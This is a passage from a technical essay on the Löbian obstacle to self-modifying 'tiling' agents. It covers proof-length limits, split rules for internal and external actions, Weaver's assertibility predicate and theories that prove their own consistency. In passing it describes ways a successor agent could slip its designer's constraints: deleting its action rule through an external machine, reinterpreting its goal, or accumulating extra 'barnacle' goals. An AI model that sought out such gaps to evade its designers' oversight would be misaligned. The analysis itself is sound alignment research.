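Line 5 depends on the assumption having one proof for all k. If T needed a new and longer proof of □ₖp(k) → p(k) for each limit, the proof of L(k) would also grow and might no longer fit within g. A1 can therefore verify A0's proofs up to one particular limit without harm. The obstacle arises when A1 looks for a single argument that covers every limit. In that case T would prove that entering 3 and 5 achieves the goal, and an A0 with a high enough limit could find this proof and act on it.

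*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains that the bounds on Con(n) also imply Gödel's second theorem. If T proved "for every n, Con(n)", it could prove any particular case by filling in the number, which takes only about log n additional characters. For large n, the resulting proof would be shorter than n^ε, which Friedman's lower bound rules out.

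Critch's derivation also depends on how the length of T's proof that a given proof exists grows with the length of the given proof. Critch expected this growth to be roughly linear in practical systems, and a 2019 journal version of the theorem assumes that it is. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) replaced the assumption with a proof, for a version of PA, that the growth is at most a polynomial of degree 16. They checked the result in Lean, where this step alone took 96,000 lines of code.

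Such a weak bound is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs much shorter than k, but it gives little information about how large k must be. For example, (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays below k only once k exceeds about 3.5 × 10³². The theorem proves that a threshold exists but does not give its value, so it does not show that the obstacle affects agents with realistic limits.

### Successors of successors

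With a limit on proof length, the obstacle no longer stops a parent from approving a single successor, but the approval proof must fit within the parent's own limit. In a tiling design, this applies in every generation. Suppose, for illustration, that approving a successor with limit N takes a proof of 10N characters. A parent with a limit of 10¹² characters can then approve a successor with a limit of 10¹¹, and after twelve generations the limit is down to a single character. If the proof needs N² characters, a limit of 10¹⁶ falls to 10⁸, then 10⁴, then 100, then 10.

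To avoid this decline, a parent must be able to approve a successor whose limit is at least as high as its own. Duclaux and colleagues call it an open question whether Con(n) has a proof of about n symbols. Even if it does, A1 needs room for the rest of its argument, including the facts about A0's code.

They also show that proving a search will fail can require a longer proof than the search itself allows. Their example is a program that searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it will defect against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Any such proof would be false, since finding it makes the program cooperate. In a sound theory the search therefore fails and the program defects. But a proof of at most k symbols that the search fails would also show that the program defects, which is what the program was searching for, so no such proof can exist.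 This matters to A1 because one way to approve A0 is to prove that its search will never find a proof in favor of a bad action.

Approving a successor with a stronger theory probably requires much longer proofs. Pudlák conjectures that if T proves the consistency of a theory S, then proofs in S that T has no contradiction up to length n grow faster than any polynomial in n. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) points out that such a proof would rule out only contradictions much shorter than itself. Some new axioms avoid this growth, however. For certain theories S, Pavel Hrubeš found true sentences that S does not prove, but for which S can prove that adding them creates no contradiction up to length n, with a proof whose length is polynomial in n.

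*Working through a small tiling result* tentatively attributes the failure of such designs to requiring a proof of fixed length to justify trust in future proofs of any length. It suggests dealing with each successor as it arises. T can partly support this approach. According to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories*, if T is suitable, even a weak theory of arithmetic proves that for every n, T has a proof of Con(n). A1 therefore knows in advance that a consistency proof will be available for every limit a later successor might have.

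Under the 2013 rule, this knowledge is not enough. A1 needs Con(n) itself for limits it cannot foresee, but it has only the fact that T proves Con(n), and inferring Con(n) from that fact again requires the soundness schema. Foresight thus removes the obstacle when A1 holds the actual proof. A known length limit also removes it, but requires computation instead. The obstacle returns for an open-ended line of successors with no fixed limit.

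## Separate or wider rules for approving successors

Under the naturalistic principle, A1 follows the same rule in everything it does, including building A0. A designer could drop this principle but keep the rest of the 2013 design, including the shared theory T and a successor whose actions A1 cannot foresee. A1 could then follow a separate rule when it rewrites itself, or a single rule that accepts more than a direct proof of the goal.

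### A separate rule for internal changes

In section 5.3 of their 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider an agent with a fixed boundary between itself and the world. Before taking an external action, such as entering numbers in a register, the agent must prove that the action achieves G. For an internal change, such as installing a new program, it must prove only that every later action will obey this same two-part rule.

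Let ψ(a) be the sentence that action a meets the standard. The agent performs a only if T ⊢ ψ(a), where ψ(a) is defined as follows (∧ means "and"):

(a is external → (a → G)) ∧ (a is internal → (a → for every b, b → □ψ(b))).

The variable b ranges over whatever the agent might do after a. The formula ψ appears in its own definition, but only inside □, where it is represented by its code number, so such a formula exists by the diagonal lemma.

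Suppose A1 considers rewriting itself as A0, which follows the same rule. This is an internal change, so A1 needs

T ⊢ A0 → for every b, b → □ψ(b).

A1 can verify this from A0's source code, because A0 acts only when it has a proof that the action meets the standard. In the five-line argument this was only the first line, and A1 still had to infer "b achieves G" from "A0 has a proof that b achieves G". Now A1 can stop there. Löb's theorem still holds for T, but the approval no longer contains a step of the form □φ → φ. A0 can approve a copy of itself in the same way, so the design tiles.

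The rule also does not allow bad actions. Entering 3 and 5 is an external action, so its ψ is just b → G, which contains no □ to which Löb's theorem could apply. However, A1 never concludes that A0 will achieve the goal; only someone who trusts T from outside can conclude that.

The same idea works in a smaller model, from the 2017 post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*. A program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, whose source code it can read, as its successor. Taking chocolate corresponds to an external action, and accepting a successor corresponds to an internal change. The program should take the chocolate, and so should every program in any chain of successors that starts with it. If a program accepts only successors it can prove will meet this standard, it rejects a copy of itself, which is the Löbian obstacle.

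In 2025, *Working through a small tiling result* changed the standard so that a program counts as good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good in this same sense. Consider a program that takes the chocolate and accepts exactly those successors that T proves good. Everything it accepts is provably good by construction, so T proves that the program itself is good, and the program accepts its own copy. But it still rejects some reasonable successors, such as a program that accepts others when it can prove that their goodness is provable. To approve that successor, the first program would have to infer □φ from □□φ, which requires another instance of the soundness schema.

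### The boundary between agent and world

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff object to the split rule because it depends on the boundary between the agent and the world. A processor on sale in a shop is part of the world, so buying it is an external action, and A1 needs a proof that the purchase leads to G. The processor is useful only for what the agent will later work out with it, so the proof would have to rely on the agent's own future proofs, which brings back line 3. The same problem arises for a successor that runs on a separate computer.

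Suppose A1 can also build a machine that enters 2 and 6 in the registers and then deletes A1's action rule. Building the machine is an external action, and T proves that it achieves G, so the split rule permits it. The clause about internal changes would have forbidden the deletion, but it never applies because A1's action is external.

Classifying more actions as internal creates the opposite problem, because internal changes need no proof of G. For instance, the agent is allowed to switch itself off, because an agent that takes no further actions cannot break the rule. If entering 3 and 5 counted as internal, A1 could also enter them, provided it did nothing afterwards. The designer therefore has to classify every possible action correctly in advance, including the use of devices that do not exist yet.

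The designer also has to freeze how the agent interprets its goal. The clause about internal changes ensures that a later agent has proofs of sentences containing G, but the rest of the program determines what the symbols in G refer to. Suppose a rewrite connected the word "register" to two boxes on a sheet of paper. The new agent could prove the same sentences and obey the same rule while writing 2 and 6 on the paper. The designer can prevent this by forbidding changes to that part of the program, but then the agent cannot revise its interpretation when it learns the designer described the world badly. The 2013 rule needs no such ban, because A1 would have to prove that the new agent achieves G as A1 understands it.

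A successor can also add goals of its own. Let H be the sentence "the larger number is in the first register", and suppose a successor acts only on a proof that its action achieves both G and H. Any such proof also yields a proof of G, so the successor obeys the split rule, and A1 may turn itself into it. The successor will enter 6 and 2 rather than 2 and 6. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call such extra goals "barnacles".

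H is harmless, but later successors can keep it and add more goals. If a successor also requires the smaller number to be in the first register, no action satisfies all its goals, so it never acts. Other barnacles could be harmful in ways that G does not cover, such as using as much electricity as possible. Proving that an agent will achieve G does not prove that it will pursue *only* G. This gap comes from the premise of good-enough success. The 2013 rule has the same gap, but the Löbian obstacle prevents the approval under that rule anyway.

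The split rule removes the obstacle for rewrites inside the boundary, but the obstacle remains outside it. The agent also has to treat a new computer differently depending on whether someone has plugged it in.

### Accepting a proof that a proof exists

A designer can avoid this boundary by keeping one rule for all actions and making it more permissive. In the interview *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Weaver described a builder who must prove that a spaceship won't blow up before building it. The proof is tedious, so the builder writes a program to fill in the details and proves that the program works correctly. When the program reports success, the builder knows that a proof exists. But a builder who reasons only in T still cannot conclude that the ship is safe without checking the whole proof line by line.

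The first remedy Weaver considers is to change what permits an action. If a proof of A would permit the action, a proof of □A would too. The builder can then act without deriving A from □A, so this does not conflict with Löb's theorem. The same change can be repeated for □□A and so on.

A1 can also approve a successor this way when the number of boxes has a fixed maximum. Suppose A1 accepts b → G with up to nine boxes in front of it, and A0 accepts up to eight. If A0 acts on a proof of □□□□□□□□(b → G), then A1 knows that this sentence is provable. This adds a ninth box, which A1 still accepts. If A0 also accepted nine, A1 would need to accept ten. Weaver described the same descent from nine to eight to seven, using a related operator in place of provability. The ninth successor needs a direct proof of b → G and cannot approve another agent like itself.

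The descending theories T₇, T₆ and so on ran out in the same way, but *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, a post from December 2013, points out that every agent here keeps the full theory T. If T is sound, it proves □φ only when it also proves φ. The last agent can therefore in principle justify every individual action that the first could, although it may need much longer to find the proofs.

To stop the decline, a designer might accept any number of boxes. Let σ(b) be the sentence "b → G holds, or it holds with some number k of boxes in front of it". A0 acts when it has a proof of σ(b), so A1 knows □σ(b), but its own standard requires σ(b). A1 cannot derive σ(b) by adding one to A0's number of boxes, because a proof that some number exists need not specify which one. T cannot even rule out that the number is one of the extra elements of a nonstandard model. Deriving σ(b) from □σ(b) requires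 the soundness schema, so the unlimited version fails to approve its own copy.

*Naturalistic trust among AIs* uses a parable to explain why this refusal may be right. A mathematician believes a theorem because her thesis advisor vouches for it. The advisor trusted her own advisor in the same way, and so on through an infinite past. Each has checked that the previous one reasons by the same rules, but nobody has proved the theorem. Suppose instead that everyone must state a number of levels, and that it must be higher than the number stated by any predecessor they rely on. The numbers fall with each step back, so the chain must end at someone who has proved the theorem.

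Even with many boxes, the rule has other gaps for the builder of the spaceship. Suppose the builder can prove that the ship is safe if the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open in 2014) is true, and that a proof of the ship's safety exists if the hypothesis is false. The builder then knows that the ship is either safe or provably safe. This ought to be enough, but the builder can't prove either one alone, so the rule still forbids building the ship.

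General statements cause a similar difficulty. T proves that, for every number n, it can prove "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". If n codes no such proof, a finite check confirms this, and if n does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything. But T cannot prove the general statement that no number codes such a proof, because that statement expresses T's consistency. An agent that needs to prove a general statement before it acts may therefore be unable to act, even if it knows that every instance is provable.

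Ignoring the boxes altogether would permit too much. As *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* notes, PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1". Dropping "PA proves" from both halves of that conditional gives "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which amounts to the false claim that PA is inconsistent. Weaver's main proposal replaces provability with an operator called assertibility.

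### A rule that refers to itself

It is also possible to avoid counting boxes by letting the rule refer to itself. Let χ(b) be a sentence for which T proves

χ(b) ↔ ((b → G) ∨ □χ(b)).

An agent may perform b if it proves χ(b). This rule makes it easy for A1 to approve A0. If A0 performs b, it has proved χ(b), so □χ(b) is true, and χ(b) is then true by definition. It may seem that some agent must eventually prove b → G before any agent can act under this rule.

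The right-to-left half of the definition gives T ⊢ □χ(b) → χ(b), so T ⊢ χ(b) by Löb's theorem, just as T proves Henkin's sentence H. This holds for every action b, including entering 3 and 5, so the rule permits every action. T remains consistent because χ(b) no longer implies that b achieves anything.

The split rule also refers to itself, but its condition for an external action contains no □. Its condition for an internal change is about what the agent does later, whereas □χ(b) allows a proof about b to count in favor of b itself.

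A similar failure occurs in the chocolate model. Suppose program X accepts Y whenever PA proves "if X is a winner, then so is Y", where a winner is a program whose chains of successors all take the chocolate. By this definition, if X is a winner and accepts Y, then Y is a winner too. PA can therefore prove that if the conditional is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves the conditional for any Y, so X accepts every program, including those that refuse the chocolate.

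*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* fixes this by counting steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses the chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that refuses, and so on. X accepts Y if PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. X accepts itself, since no program loses in fewer steps than itself. Löb's theorem no longer makes every Y acceptable, because X's acceptance of Y guarantees only that Y is safe for one step fewer than X. If PA is sound, X is also a winner. X cannot lose in one step, so no successor it accepts can either. X therefore cannot lose in two steps, and the same reasoning extends to any number of steps.

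Here the obstacle disappears without a shrinking allowance of boxes, and X can accept modified versions of itself. But like the split-rule agent, X uses a separate rule for successors. It has to prove only that Y is no worse than X, not that accepting Y leads to chocolate.

### Assistants that think but do not act

Weaver also suggested in 2013 that the parent could forbid its successor to act. A0 would then only search for proofs and report what it finds, and A1 would perform every action. An agent that rewrites itself could apply this idea by putting some of its code off limits. For example, it might improve its search for proofs but not the part that decides when to act.

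This is easier than approving an agent that acts, because A1 can deal with one report at a time. If A0 supplies a full proof, A0 serves as the untrusted suggester, and A1 can check the proof and act under the 2013 rule. If the proof is too long to check, A1 can act on the report alone under the more permissive rule that accepts □(b → G), but it must first prove that A0 works correctly. A commenter on *Naturalistic trust among AIs* objected that any real theorem prover has some chance of error. The reply was that a real agent would have to reason with probabilities, but nobody yet understood how to do this for logical statements.

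The post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that an agent can believe that its logic is sound without proving it, and can therefore leave the search for proofs to subordinates with more computing power. In the comments, a critic objected that this would let the agent trust a subordinate that uses only the logic, but not one that also acts on the belief that the logic is sound. The post's author replied that the subordinate does not need the belief. That is true of an assistant that only proves theorems, but a full successor would need the belief to delegate work in the same way.

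A think-only assistant therefore makes the obstacle matter less, because the successor only proves theorems, but the obstacle remains for successors that act. A1 must still carry out every action itself, so it must be fast enough and in a position to do so. If only A0 can reach the registers, A1 can learn that 2 and 6 are the right numbers but cannot enter them.

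## Weaver's agents, which act on what is assertible

Nik Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, had worked for years on truth and circularity when he read the 2013 paper on tiling agents. That December he gave a tutorial on his response at a MIRI workshop, according to MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013). The response, *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, adds a predicate for assertibility to the agent's theory. According to its abstract, such a system, if arithmetically sound, "effectively verifies its own soundness". By Löb's theorem, no consistent theory proves its own soundness schema, so "verifies" must mean something other than proving that schema.

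### Proofs that compel acceptance

A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. In mathematics, this means a proof in the everyday sense, an argument that compels a rational person to accept the conclusion. The argument does not have to belong to any particular formal theory. For example, anyone who recognizes that PA is sound has a compelling argument that PA is consistent, so "PA is consistent" is assertible although PA does not prove it. The same is true of every stronger theory one comes to accept. In *The semantic conception of proof* (2011), Weaver therefore took this kind of proof as a basic notion and looked for its laws.

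Let Wφ be the sentence "φ is assertible" (W for "warranted"). Like □, W applies to the code numbers of sentences, and these sentences may themselves contain W. Weaver's axioms are as follows.

- "φ and ψ" is assertible exactly when both φ and ψ are.
- "φ or ψ" is assertible exactly when at least one of them is.
- If "if φ then ψ" is assertible and φ is assertible, then so is ψ.
- If φ(n) is assertible for some number n, then so is "there is an n such that φ(n)".
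- "For every n, φ(n)" is assertible exactly when φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on all are.
- Capture: if φ, then φ is assertible (φ → Wφ).

Formal provability does not obey the fifth axiom, since a theory can prove every instance of a general statement without proving the statement itself. Weaver justified the axiom in 2011 by arguing that one can combine the proofs of separate cases into a single proof if proofs may be as large as the range of cases. For a statement about all numbers, the combined proof may be infinitely long, so a sentence can be assertible even if no agent could ever write out its justification.

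Weaver justifies capture using intuitionistic logic, in which a proof of "if φ then ψ" is an argument that compels anyone who grants φ to accept ψ. Anyone who has a proof of φ can recognize it as a proof and conclude that φ is assertible. Capture may seem too strong because it appears to mean that every truth has a proof, but it doesn't mean that under this reading of "if".

Intuitionistic logic omits the law of excluded middle, "φ or not φ". Weaver does not assume this law for sentences about assertibility, because two supposed proofs might each depend on the other's validity, and then nothing might settle whether either is valid. He adds the law's instances for ordinary arithmetic as axioms, so the agent can still calculate in the usual way.

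The axioms also omit the converse of capture, Wφ → φ, which Weaver calls release. Adopting release as an axiom would mean affirming that all proofs are sound, including those that use release, even though it seems obvious that whatever has a perfect justification is true. Weaver (2025), in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, compared adopting release to an axiom system affirming its own consistency. Weaver (2025), in *Truth and meaningfulness*, rejected even the single instance "if 0 = 1 is assertible, then 0 = 1". He argued that people keep extending the axioms they accept, with no outside guarantee that these will always be consistent.

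### "This sentence is not assertible"

We can see what release would do by considering a sentence L that is provably equivalent to ¬WL, "L is not assertible". The diagonal lemma guarantees that such a sentence exists.

1. Suppose L. Then ¬WL by the equivalence, but also WL by capture.
2. ¬L. The supposition led to a contradiction.
3. W¬L. Capture, from line 2.
4. WL → W⊥. If L is assertible as well as ¬L, then so is a contradiction, and therefore 0 = 1.

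With release, the theory would prove both L and ¬L, because WL → L and ¬L together give ¬WL, which is equivalent to L. With excluded middle, it would prove W⊥, meaning that 0 = 1 is assertible. Either WL or ¬WL would hold. If WL holds, line 4 gives W⊥. If ¬WL holds, then so does L, which contradicts line 2, and W⊥ follows because everything follows from a contradiction. Without release or excluded middle, the argument ends at line 4.

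Even so, the theory comes close to a contradiction. Suppose that 0 = 1 is not assertible. By line 4, L is not assertible either, so L holds, which contradicts line 2. The theory therefore refutes the claim that 0 = 1 is not assertible. In classical logic, this would prove that 0 = 1 is assertible. In intuitionistic logic it does not, and Weaver takes it to mean only that we cannot rule out that 0 = 1 is assertible.

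### Assertible soundness

Weaver's construction starts with a recursively enumerable theory S that extends PA. He adds W and the axioms above, and then one more axiom, which states that all the axioms so far are assertible. Let T be the resulting theory and □ the provability predicate for T. Theorem 3.1 in the 2013 paper has two parts:

T ⊢ for every sentence φ, □φ → Wφ.

T ⊢ W("T is consistent").

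T proves the first part by showing, line by line, that every sentence in an arbitrary proof is assertible. By the added axiom, all the other axioms are assertible, and by capture, so is the added axiom itself. Every other line follows from earlier ones by the rule that infers ψ from φ and "if φ then ψ", and by the third axiom for W, ψ is assertible if both premises are. For the second part, T proves that each sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" is provable. Each of these sentences is then assertible by the first part, so by the fifth axiom it is assertible that no n codes a proof of 0 = 1.

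Weaver's earlier systems also had a rule of inference called release, which allows one to conclude φ after proving Wφ. The 2013 paper leaves this rule out because each use of it in a proof of φ would add another W to the conclusion of Theorem 3.1.

Theorem 3.2, which is proved outside T, states that if S is sound and φ is a false sentence of arithmetic, then T does not prove φ, Wφ, WWφ or any longer sentence of this kind. Weaver proves it by rejecting sentences in stages. At stage 0 he rejects every false sentence of arithmetic but nothing of the form Wφ. At each later stage he rejects Wφ if he rejected φ at the stage before. He never rejects an axiom of T, and the rule of inference never leads from unrejected sentences to a rejected one.

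The theorem requires S to be sound as well as consistent. Suppose S is PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". Then T proves □⊥, because T contains PA. By Theorem 3.1 it also proves W⊥. Since every sentence follows from ⊥, T proves that every sentence is assertible.

Löb's theorem applies to T like any other recursively enumerable theory with basic arithmetic, since the theorem's proof does not use excluded middle. T therefore proves □φ → φ only for sentences φ that it already proves. Theorem 3.1 gives □φ → Wφ instead, and getting from Wφ to φ requires release, the implication Wφ → φ. If T proved release for some sentence φ, then together with Theorem 3.1 it would prove □φ → φ, and so φ itself by Löb's theorem. T thus proves release only for sentences it already proves.

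This makes the verified property much weaker than soundness. T's axioms remain true if W applies to every sentence, including 0 = 1, and Weaver uses this interpretation to show that T is consistent if S is. Under this interpretation, Theorem 3.1 holds but is uninformative. It also follows that a consistent T cannot prove that any given sentence is not assertible. Weaver's names for the two parts of Theorem 3.1, "assertible soundness" and "assertible consistency", are more accurate than the paper's title.

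Theorem 3.2 offers assurance to the designer, who has to assume that S is sound. The agent, however, cannot prove that T never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, because this would establish T's consistency. As in the 2013 design, the designer's trust in the theory therefore cannot be proved within the theory.

Kornell (2017), in *On sequents of Σ formulas*, adapted Weaver's idea but doubted that there is any complete, objective notion of a conclusive demonstration. Kornell's version defines assertibility relative to a chosen theory and gives up capture in its full form. Kornell still shows that certain assertible sentences are true, roughly those that a procedure can confirm by halting. But this result assumes the validity of a hierarchy of theories built on the first, each of which affirms the validity of those below it.

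### Acting on Wφ

Under Weaver's "box rule", Wφ licenses any action that φ licenses, just as □φ did under his simpler remedy. The paper applies this rule to four situations in which an agent that reasons in T seems entitled to act but cannot.

- In naturalistic trust, an assistant that also uses T reports that it has proved φ. The agent concludes □φ, and then Wφ by Theorem 3.1.
- In reflective trust, the agent itself establishes that a proof of φ exists, but the proof is too long to carry out. The same step gives Wφ.
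- In reflectively coherent trust, the agent knows that T proves each of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, but cannot prove the general statement. All the instances are assertible, so by the fifth axiom the general statement is too.
- In disjunctive trust, the agent knows that φ is either true or provable, like the spaceship builder with the Riemann hypothesis. Capture yields Wφ in the first case and Theorem 3.1 in the second.

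A rule that only accepted □φ in place of φ would handle just the first two. Weaver's rule also avoids the problem with deleting every "PA proves" from a sentence. This is because Theorem 3.1 allows inferring W from □ but not □ from W, and no axiom allows inferring "'if φ then ψ' is assertible" from "if Wφ then Wψ".

The box rule makes the soundness of S more important. If S is sound, the rule never permits an action on the basis of a false sentence of arithmetic. The rule permits every action if S is the unsound but consistent system described above.

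The box rule also applies to its own results, so WWφ licenses whatever φ does, and so does φ with any other fixed number of W's. Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky raised an objection to unlimited boxes in *Naturalistic trust among AIs* that therefore also applies here. An agent that knows only that some number of W's is enough has no particular sentence that licenses the action.

### Licensing a successor

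In all four situations, the agent itself takes the action. To build a successor that acts, the parent has to approve whatever the successor may later decide. The missing step in the original five-line argument was □(b → G) → (b → G). Theorem 3.1 supplies □(b → G) → W(b → G). If A0 performs b, capture gives Wb, so A1 can conclude that G is assertible. Leaving the null outcome aside, A1 has proved

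A0 → WG.

The original rule requires A0 → G, and the box rule would also accept W(A0 → G). A1 has neither, because it cannot move W to the front of the conditional.

The designer could let A1 act on a proof of A0 → WG. But if A0 follows the same relaxed rule, it acts on proofs of b → WG, from which A1 can conclude only WWG. The seemingly harmless axiom WWφ → Wφ would reduce the two W's to one, but it would also make every statement assertible, including that entering 3 and 5 achieves the goal. Theorem 3.1 gives □Wφ → WWφ, so T would prove □Wφ → Wφ and therefore, by Löb's theorem, Wφ for every φ.

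Each successor must therefore accept one W fewer than its parent, and any fixed number runs out, as it did with boxes. Weaver makes the chain infinite by leaving the numbers unspecified. He adds constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on to the theory, with the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. The agents M₁, M₂, M₃ and their successors all reason in this theory. M₁ may perform an action b if it can prove b → W<sup>κ₁</sup>G, where the exponent gives the number of W's. M₂ uses κ₂, M₃ uses κ₃, and so on. M₁ can then reason about M₂ as follows.

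1. If M₂ performs b, then □(b → W<sup>κ₂</sup>G). This comes from M₂'s code.
2. In that case, W(b → W<sup>κ₂</sup>G). Theorem 3.1.
3. Also Wb. Capture.
4. So WW<sup>κ₂</sup>G. The third axiom for W, from lines 2 and 3.
5. This is W<sup>κ₁</sup>G, because κ₁ = κ₂ + 1.

M₁ must also prove that M₂ will do something. Weaver suggests that the goal could count an exhaustive but unsuccessful search as acceptable, much as the 2013 rule allows ∅. M₁ may then build M₂, and by the same argument M₂ may build M₃. Shifting every constant by one place turns each agent's rule into its neighbor's, although the rules appear to become stricter along the chain. Weaver explained in Muehlhauser's interview that all the agents therefore have the same formal strength.

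Ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite set of the new axioms. With three constants, for instance, we can set κ₁ = 3, κ₂ = 2 and κ₃ = 1. A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of these axioms, so a consistent theory such as S stays consistent when we add them all. But no ordinary numbers satisfy all the axioms together, because a countdown from an ordinary number must end. In any model, the constants must therefore stand for the extra elements beyond the ordinary numbers.

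Weaver called the construction "admittedly nonstandard" and suggested thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number. He assumed without proof that versions of both theorems hold for the theory with the new constants. The original Theorem 3.2 covers only ordinary numbers of W's, so it does not show that W<sup>κ₁</sup>G is a safe basis for action. The chain also breaks the box rule, since a proof of W(b → W<sup>κ₁</sup>G) does not permit M₁ to perform b. Weaver mentioned transfinite numbers of W's as a possible remedy but did not work it out.

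Weaver doubted that the problem, as then posed, had a standard solution. In the 2014 interview he said that a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong had since made this idea precise. The danger is that each agent hands its goal to a duplicate forever, as with the button that nobody presses. The κ's never reach zero, so nothing guarantees that some agent in the chain has a direct proof that its action achieves G. By the time of the interview, Weaver preferred Fallenstein's approach, which uses a single unspecified constant, and felt that "something essential is missing from our current problem description".

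## Theories that prove their own consistency

Weaver kept Löb's theorem and added a second predicate, so that T proved only that its own consistency is assertible. A designer can instead change the theory so that Löb's theorem no longer applies. The theorem's proof uses the diagonal lemma and three derivability conditions: necessitation, distribution and internal necessitation. A consistent theory that proves a sentence of the form ¬□⊥, which expresses its own consistency, must therefore violate at least one of these four requirements.

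A1 needs more than consistency, however, because its argument requires that whatever A0 proves is true. Consistency is enough to rule out a proof of a claim that calculation refutes, such as 3 × 5 = 12, because the proof and the calculation would together yield a contradiction.

To argue from consistency to trust for all such claims at once, T must prove two general facts. The first is that a proof exists for whatever a finite calculation shows, which is how T normally establishes internal necessitation. The second is distribution, which says that two proofs combine into a longer one. But if T proves both in full, Löb's theorem applies and T cannot prove its own consistency.

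### Weak arithmetic

Since 1993, the logician Dan Willard has studied theories that prove their own consistency, and in 2001 he published a paper on these "self-verifying systems". In ordinary arithmetic, addition and multiplication are total, meaning that any two numbers have a sum and a product. Willard's 2001 systems do not prove this. Their basic operations include subtraction and division, which never give a result larger than the number they start from, and the systems define sums and products in terms of these operations. Such a system can prove that 2 times 6 is 12, because 12 divided by 6 is exactly 2, but it cannot prove that *every* pair of numbers has a product. Willard's *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2020) describes multiplication in such systems as a three-way relation between numbers rather than a total function.

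Proofs are coded as numbers. Distribution and internal necessitation both state that if certain proofs exist, so does another, usually longer one. A theory that cannot prove that larger numbers exist may therefore be unable to prove that these longer proofs exist.

Willard then adds an axiom stating that the whole system, including this axiom, is consistent, so the system can prove its own consistency in one line. Adding such an axiom to PA would create a contradiction, and the hard part is to show from outside Willard's system that it does not create one there.

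The result is fragile. Some of Willard's constructions use semantic tableaux, a proof method that breaks sentences into parts and has no rule for deriving ψ from φ and "if φ then ψ". *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) reports that two of these constructions fail if the base theory assumes that multiplication is total.

Removing induction from PA is not enough to escape Gödel's theorem. It leaves Robinson arithmetic, in which internal necessitation may fail (Grobner, 2026, *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*). But Pudlák proved that no consistent, recursively enumerable theory that extends Robinson arithmetic proves its own consistency in the usual form. His proof shows that if such a theory did, so would another that satisfies all three derivability conditions, which Gödel's theorem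 rules out. According to *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (Pakhomov, 2019), the result extends to theories that prove only that every number has a next number. Some of Willard's systems escape it because they do not prove even that.

Pakhomov's theory also proves its own consistency without a self-referential axiom. It is a theory of sets with a separate axiom for each number 0, 1, 2 and so on, stating that the number exists. It does not prove that every number has a successor. Any one proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, so it needs numbers only up to some limit, and a finite collection of sets can satisfy every axiom in the proof. No collection satisfies a contradiction, so the proof cannot end in one. Pakhomov relates the theory to a stronger system of arithmetic to show that the theory itself proves this conclusion.

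Yudkowsky and Herreshoff could not turn Willard's systems into agents that tile indefinitely. In such a system, A1 can prove that A0 will not derive a contradiction, but A1 still cannot infer in general that what A0 proves is true. The weak arithmetic also makes it hard to describe the world. If numbers represent time steps, a theory that does not prove that every number has a successor cannot prove that there is always time for another generation. Adding the missing arithmetic makes Gödel's theorem apply again.

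### Other definitions of provability

A designer can also keep PA and change the formula that stands for provability. Solomon Feferman did this by listing the axioms of PA in a fixed order and counting an axiom only if it is consistent with all the axioms before it. If PA is consistent, every axiom counts, so this is just an unusual description of PA. But PA can prove that the axioms that count are consistent, because a contradiction would use finitely many of them, and the last of these in the list would not have counted.

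Necessitation still holds because, for each particular axiom, PA proves that it counts. Distribution also holds, because combining two proofs introduces no new axioms. Internal necessitation must therefore be the condition that fails. Showing that an axiom counts requires showing that no contradiction will ever turn up, which a finite calculation cannot confirm in general.

The new predicate does not help A1. A0's program can check whether a line is an axiom of PA, but it cannot mechanically check whether that axiom counts. So A1 can conclude from the code only that an ordinary proof exists. To conclude that there is a proof using only axioms that count, A1 would have to show that all of PA's axioms count, which is the original claim that PA is consistent.

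Rosser's definition, which counts a proof only if no smaller number codes a proof of the negation, gives A0 a mechanical test. PA has a proof of 0 ≠ 1 with some code number n. A proof of 0 = 1 would count only if its code were smaller than n, and PA proves that no such proof exists. PA thus proves its own consistency in Rosser's sense. Since necessitation holds, either distribution or internal necessitation must fail, and which one depends on how the coding orders the proofs. Distribution fails, for instance, if PA cannot disprove that φ and "if φ then ψ" both have proofs that count while a proof of ¬ψ comes before any proof of ψ.

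With this predicate, A1 can prove some instances of the soundness schema that Löb's theorem would otherwise exclude. For example, T refutes 3 × 5 = 12 and can check that no number smaller than the refutation's code codes a proof of the equation. T can therefore prove "if 3 × 5 = 12 has a proof that counts, then 3 × 5 = 12" without proving the equation. But A1 can do this only for claims that T already settles. To cover all of A0's possible conclusions, A1 would have to rule out any false claim whose proof comes before its refutation. Such a claim could exist only if T were inconsistent, so A1 again needs T's consistency in the ordinary sense.

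Rosser's kind of consistency is also too easy to satisfy. In a 2019 mailing-list exchange with the logician Sergei Artemov (*Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*), the philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck pointed out that Robinson arithmetic proves the Rosser consistency of many inconsistent theories, because the first proof of 0 ≠ 1 only has to come before the first proof of 0 = 1. A successor using such an inconsistent theory could prove that any action achieves the goal.

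### Consistency as an infinite list

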